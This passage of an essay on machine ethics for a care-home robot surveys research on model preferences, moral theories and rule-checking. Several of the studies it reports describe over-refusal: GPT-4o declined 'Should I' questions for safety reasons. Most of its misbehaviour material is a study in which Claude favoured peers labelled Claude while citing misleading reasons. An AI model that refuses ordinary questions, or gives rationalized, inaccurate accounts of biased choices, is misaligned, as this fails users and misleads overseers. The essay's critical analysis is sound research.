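Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first confirmed that seven models had orderly preferences, with the fitted utilities predicting 94% of choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high, such as saving lives of a nationality it favoured, and sometimes one it had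 ranked low.

Three language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. More effort could improve the work, since work done under an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The work was also worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

This result is partly reassuring. A human nurse should wash a disliked resident as carefully as a favourite, and these models seem to have done something similar. But the experiment never made them choose between two beneficiaries, and a care robot makes that choice six times each morning. If its preferences are coherent but favour some residents over others, they could still determine whose room it enters, even if it is equally careful once inside.

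### Two theories that fit the same training cases

Suppose a designer wants the robot to follow a single theory and trains it on examples. In each of three cases, the staff decide who should get one session, and the robot learns to match their decisions.

| Case | Ada's level and gain | Ben's level and gain | Highest total | Priority view, using square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 16, gains 1 | 4, gains 2 | Ben | Ben |
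| Training 2 | 16, gains 3 | 15, gains 1 | Ada | Ada |
| Training 3 | 16, gains 2 | 9, gains 3 | Ben | Ben |
| New | 16, gains 3 | 4, gains 2 | **Ada** | **Ben** |

Both theories fit all the training cases. They disagree only when the worse-off resident also gains less, as Ben does in the care home. A thousand more cases like the first three would not distinguish between the theories, and neither would a perfect score on a test made up of such cases. The robot's choice on its first real morning will therefore depend on accidents of its training.

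Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and does not show which is right. Adding the new case to the training set, with "Ben" as the answer, would rule out maximizing the total. It would still fit both the square root, which gives Ben three of the six sessions, and the logarithm, which gives him five. The robot also could not learn from any of these cases whether it may run the lifting test on Ben, because nobody in them is used for anyone else's benefit.

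The remedy is to find cases where the theories disagree and train the robot on those. Unfortunately, people also disagree about these cases, so their answers will be less reliable where they matter most for training.

A model can seem to hold a moral theory that it lacks. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, was more utilitarian about the trolley problem than GPT-4o, which does not. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the work with other wordings. GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian because it often refused, for safety reasons, to answer a question that began "Should I", and these refusals were mistaken for Kantian objections. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, all four models tested gave mostly utilitarian answers.

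The difference between the two kinds of model partly persisted in the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing a man off a bridge. Reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers there, but they also often refused to answer or gave other answers.

Training can move a model towards one moral theory. *MoralReason* (2025) describes models that learned from 680 ambiguous scenarios, with separate chains of reasoning for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. On scenarios unlike those in training, a score for agreement with the chosen theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. Deontology may be harder to teach because its supporters agree less about what it requires. The gains show that a model can apply a learned way of reasoning to new cases, but a designer would still have to test the model on cases like Ben's, where closely related theories conflict.

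Researchers can also train two agents on different standards and compare them on new problems. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares an agent trained on "rational" preferences with one trained on "moral" preferences, using crashes in which a self-driving car must harm either its passengers or pedestrians. Here too, models often refused to answer at first because of their safety training.

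Most models probably start from a mixture of moral concerns. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside 14 open models for five concerns that psychologists distinguish: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios. Adding the difference to the model's activity while it answered shifted its moral judgements predictably. The concerns were separable but overlapping, and they were present before developers trained the models to follow instructions.

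A utilitarian and a Kantian can both care about fairness, so these concerns are not moral theories. But the result suggests that a model trained on human writing picks up several moral considerations instead of one. If so, teaching it a single theory would mean making it ignore some of what it has learned.

### How models treat other models

A robot that directs simpler machines also needs a standard for treating them. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) is the fullest study of this question. The authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 alongside GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3.

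The paper defines *welfare regard* as a tendency to take another being's good into account for that being's own sake. It measures behaviour that looks like welfare regard in seven settings and treats four of them as central.

| Role | Situation | What counted as regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subordinate model gets hostile comments on its code | Comforting it, or reporting the reviewer |
| Coworker | Another model cannot run its jobs because the queue is full | Giving up some places in the queue |
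| Peer | Another model says that it is struggling with a mathematical proof | Comforting it, or offering help |
| Researcher | A user asks for an experiment that might harm the model under study | Raising concerns, refusing, or adding protections |

Across all seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 38% for showing regard, and the other models averaged between 27% and 32%. The models differed widely in the kinds of regard they showed. Claude comforted others more than it shared with them, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Grok almost never comforted anyone but was the most likely to give up its place in the queue. In the researcher's role, Claude gave the model under study a way to leave impossible tasks in 29% of trials, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for Gemini. No model reported the hostile reviewer in more than 10% of trials.

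To find out what Claude's regard depends on, the researchers then asked it to design experiments on 66 open models of different sizes. Its concern for a model rose with the number of parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Size predicted concern better than ability did, and adding a model's score on a standard knowledge test did not improve the prediction. Claude learned the size only from names such as "Qwen3-32B". When a user wanted to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

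Labels also had a strong effect. In a variant of the coworker setting that involved buying resources, the researchers misinformed Claude about which model its peer was. Claude gave resources to a GPT model labelled Opus 51% of the time, but to an Opus model labelled GPT only 15% of the time. The effect was significant for the label but not for the actual model.

Claude's explanations obscured its favouritism towards peers labelled Claude. When it gave resources to a peer with that label, it said in 76% of sessions that it was maximising efficiency. When it kept them from a peer with another label, it said in 87% of sessions that it had to focus on its own task. It rated the two models as about equally capable, so its stated opinion of them does not explain the difference in treatment. This is a clearer mismatch between principle and conduct than any in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, because only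 the label differed between the situations.

Some of these patterns are easier to defend than others.

| Pattern | Could a utilitarian defend it? | Could a Kantian defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| More concern for larger models | Yes, if size is evidence of a capacity to suffer | Only as caution about which models might be rational agents, since Kant allows no grades of status |
| More help for a peer that expresses great distress | Yes, if the words are evidence of suffering | Yes, if the peer has moral status, because the duty to help leaves room for judgement |
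| Less intervention in a hostile exchange when it leaves more exchanges unchecked | Yes, since the others may matter as much | Yes, for a duty to help |
| More comfort for a subordinate than for a peer | Only if it does more good | Yes, if a manager takes on a special responsibility |
| More resources for a peer labelled Opus | No, since the label changes nobody's welfare | No, since a label is not a relationship or a reason to respect someone more |
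| More protection when the user mentions AI welfare research | No | No |

The rank correlation in the first row shows only that concern rises steadily with size. Nobody has shown that size is a good sign of sentience. A similar pattern between humans, such as the preference for more capable people in the speciesism study, would be indefensible.

The behavior in the second row could be dangerous in the care home. Claude mostly stayed with its own task when a peer expressed no or moderate distress, and nearly always helped when the distress was high. The researchers had scripted the peer's messages, and a manufacturer could likewise program a cleaning robot to plead for help whenever its battery ran low. A service robot with Claude's habits might then go to it while Ben sat silent in his room.

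Cassel and colleagues did not establish why the models acted as they did. A model might comfort a peer because it avoids text that sounds distressed, because it has learned to be helpful to everyone, or because it treats copies of itself as one group. It might have no view about whether the peer can be harmed. The motive matters little to a utilitarian as long as the behaviour does good, but it matters more to a Kantian. It also matters more to anyone trying to predict the robot's behaviour, because each motive would lead it to act differently in other situations.

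### Checking a learned system with explicit rules

If training cannot guarantee coherence, a designer can have a short program check the learned planner's proposals. To ensure that Ben gets his two sessions, the program only has to compare the number of sessions left that morning with the number he is still owed. When the numbers are equal, the program sends the robot to Ben, whatever the planner proposes.

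This works even if the planner is incoherent, and relatives can understand it. But the planner can satisfy the rule unhelpfully, by leaving Ben until the last two sessions of every morning, when he may be tired or asleep. The program also has to contain a positive duty, because a filter that only blocks bad proposals would not prevent neglect. A robot that ignores Ben makes no proposal for the filter to block.

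Many rules depend on facts that a program cannot count, such as what a person wants. A rule that Ben may go to the card table only if he wants to is no more reliable than the learned system that infers this from his face. HERA has the same weakness, since its verdicts depend on the effects someone enters in its file.

Logic can at least show when two duties conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes how researchers used a program called Z3, which tests whether a set of statements can all be true together. A language model found dilemmas in classic books and wrote each as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. Z3 then checked three conditions:

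1. P and D₁ can both hold.
2. P and D₂ can both hold.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold.

Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed the solver's check. The care home's last session of the morning would pass too, because the robot cannot visit Ben and deal cards in the lounge at the same time. The solver proves that no compromise exists, but not which duty should give way. The proof also does not show that the situation was translated into logic correctly. If the model left out a nurse who was free to deal the cards, the proof would still be valid even though the robot faced no real dilemma.

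The researchers used the dilemmas to train models to argue from five ethical standpoints, with the models' ratings of their own arguments as the reward. The training made them more decisive but also easy to sway. A robot that argues confidently for visiting Ben but gives way when Ada objects would be no better for Ben than one that hesitates.

Another option is to train for coherence directly. Ajayi and colleagues suggest turning their test into a reward that penalizes a model whenever it ranks an option lower after the option improves. That should remove some reversals, but a model can pass the test perfectly while giving Ada ten times as much weight as Ben. Mazeika and colleagues instead tried to replace a model's preferences with better ones by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members drawn from American census data. The model's political bias fell,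 including in new scenarios. Whether this would help Ben depends on how many of the simulated citizens had dementia and how well a language model can represent them.

### The case for a mixture

All this assumes that a robot should hold one framework. Many philosophers, including Ross, deny this and accept *pluralism*, the view that several moral principles are basic and none reduces to the others.

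The care-home case gives some support to combining the theories. Maximising the total can leave Ben with nothing, maximin can give him everything, and a ban on using people does not stop neglect. Each theory goes wrong where another does well, so a combination could avoid the worst result of each. A utilitarian can answer that these verdicts only look wrong, or that the numbers leave something out. But a designer who is unsure which theory is true has a reason to avoid building a robot that would do great harm if its one theory were false.

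A careless mixture of rules can be worse than any of them alone, even if each sounds reasonable. Suppose the designer tells the robot to choose the division with the higher total, but to choose the one that is better for Ben if the totals are within one point.

- Five sessions for Ada and one for Ben beats six and none, because the totals are 37 and 38 and Ben does better.
- Four and two beats five and one, because the totals are 36 and 37 and Ben does better.
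- Six and none beats four and two, because 38 is more than one point above 36.

The robot's preferences are now circular, so its choice depends on which two divisions it compares last. It fails the most basic test of coherence because it applies a different principle to each comparison.

The designer can avoid this by fixing the order of the principles before the robot compares any plans. For instance, the robot could first rule out any plan that uses a resident for others without consent, then rule out any division that gives someone fewer than two sessions, and then choose the remaining division with the highest total. Under these rules, Ada gets four sessions and Ben gets two. The rules come from different theories, but that is not a defect in such a robot, because it can state and follow them and they give the same answer however the staff word the question.

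Ross would object that a fixed order of duties is too rigid, since a small breach of a high-ranking duty may matter less than a large breach of a lower one. Good nurses weigh duties this way, and a language model might be flexible enough to do the same. But a system with several principles and no fixed order can find a plausible reason for almost anything. Claude cited efficiency when it helped a peer labelled Claude and its own task when it refused to help one labelled GPT. Someone who saw only one of the sessions would have thought the reason given was sound.

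A care home that prefers flexible judgement should therefore compare the robot's decisions as well as read its reasons for them. It could run the same simulated morning twice, keeping each resident's starting level and gains the same but moving "has dementia" from Ben's description to Ada's. If this changes how the robot divides sessions between them, the robot is responding to the label, whatever principle it cites.
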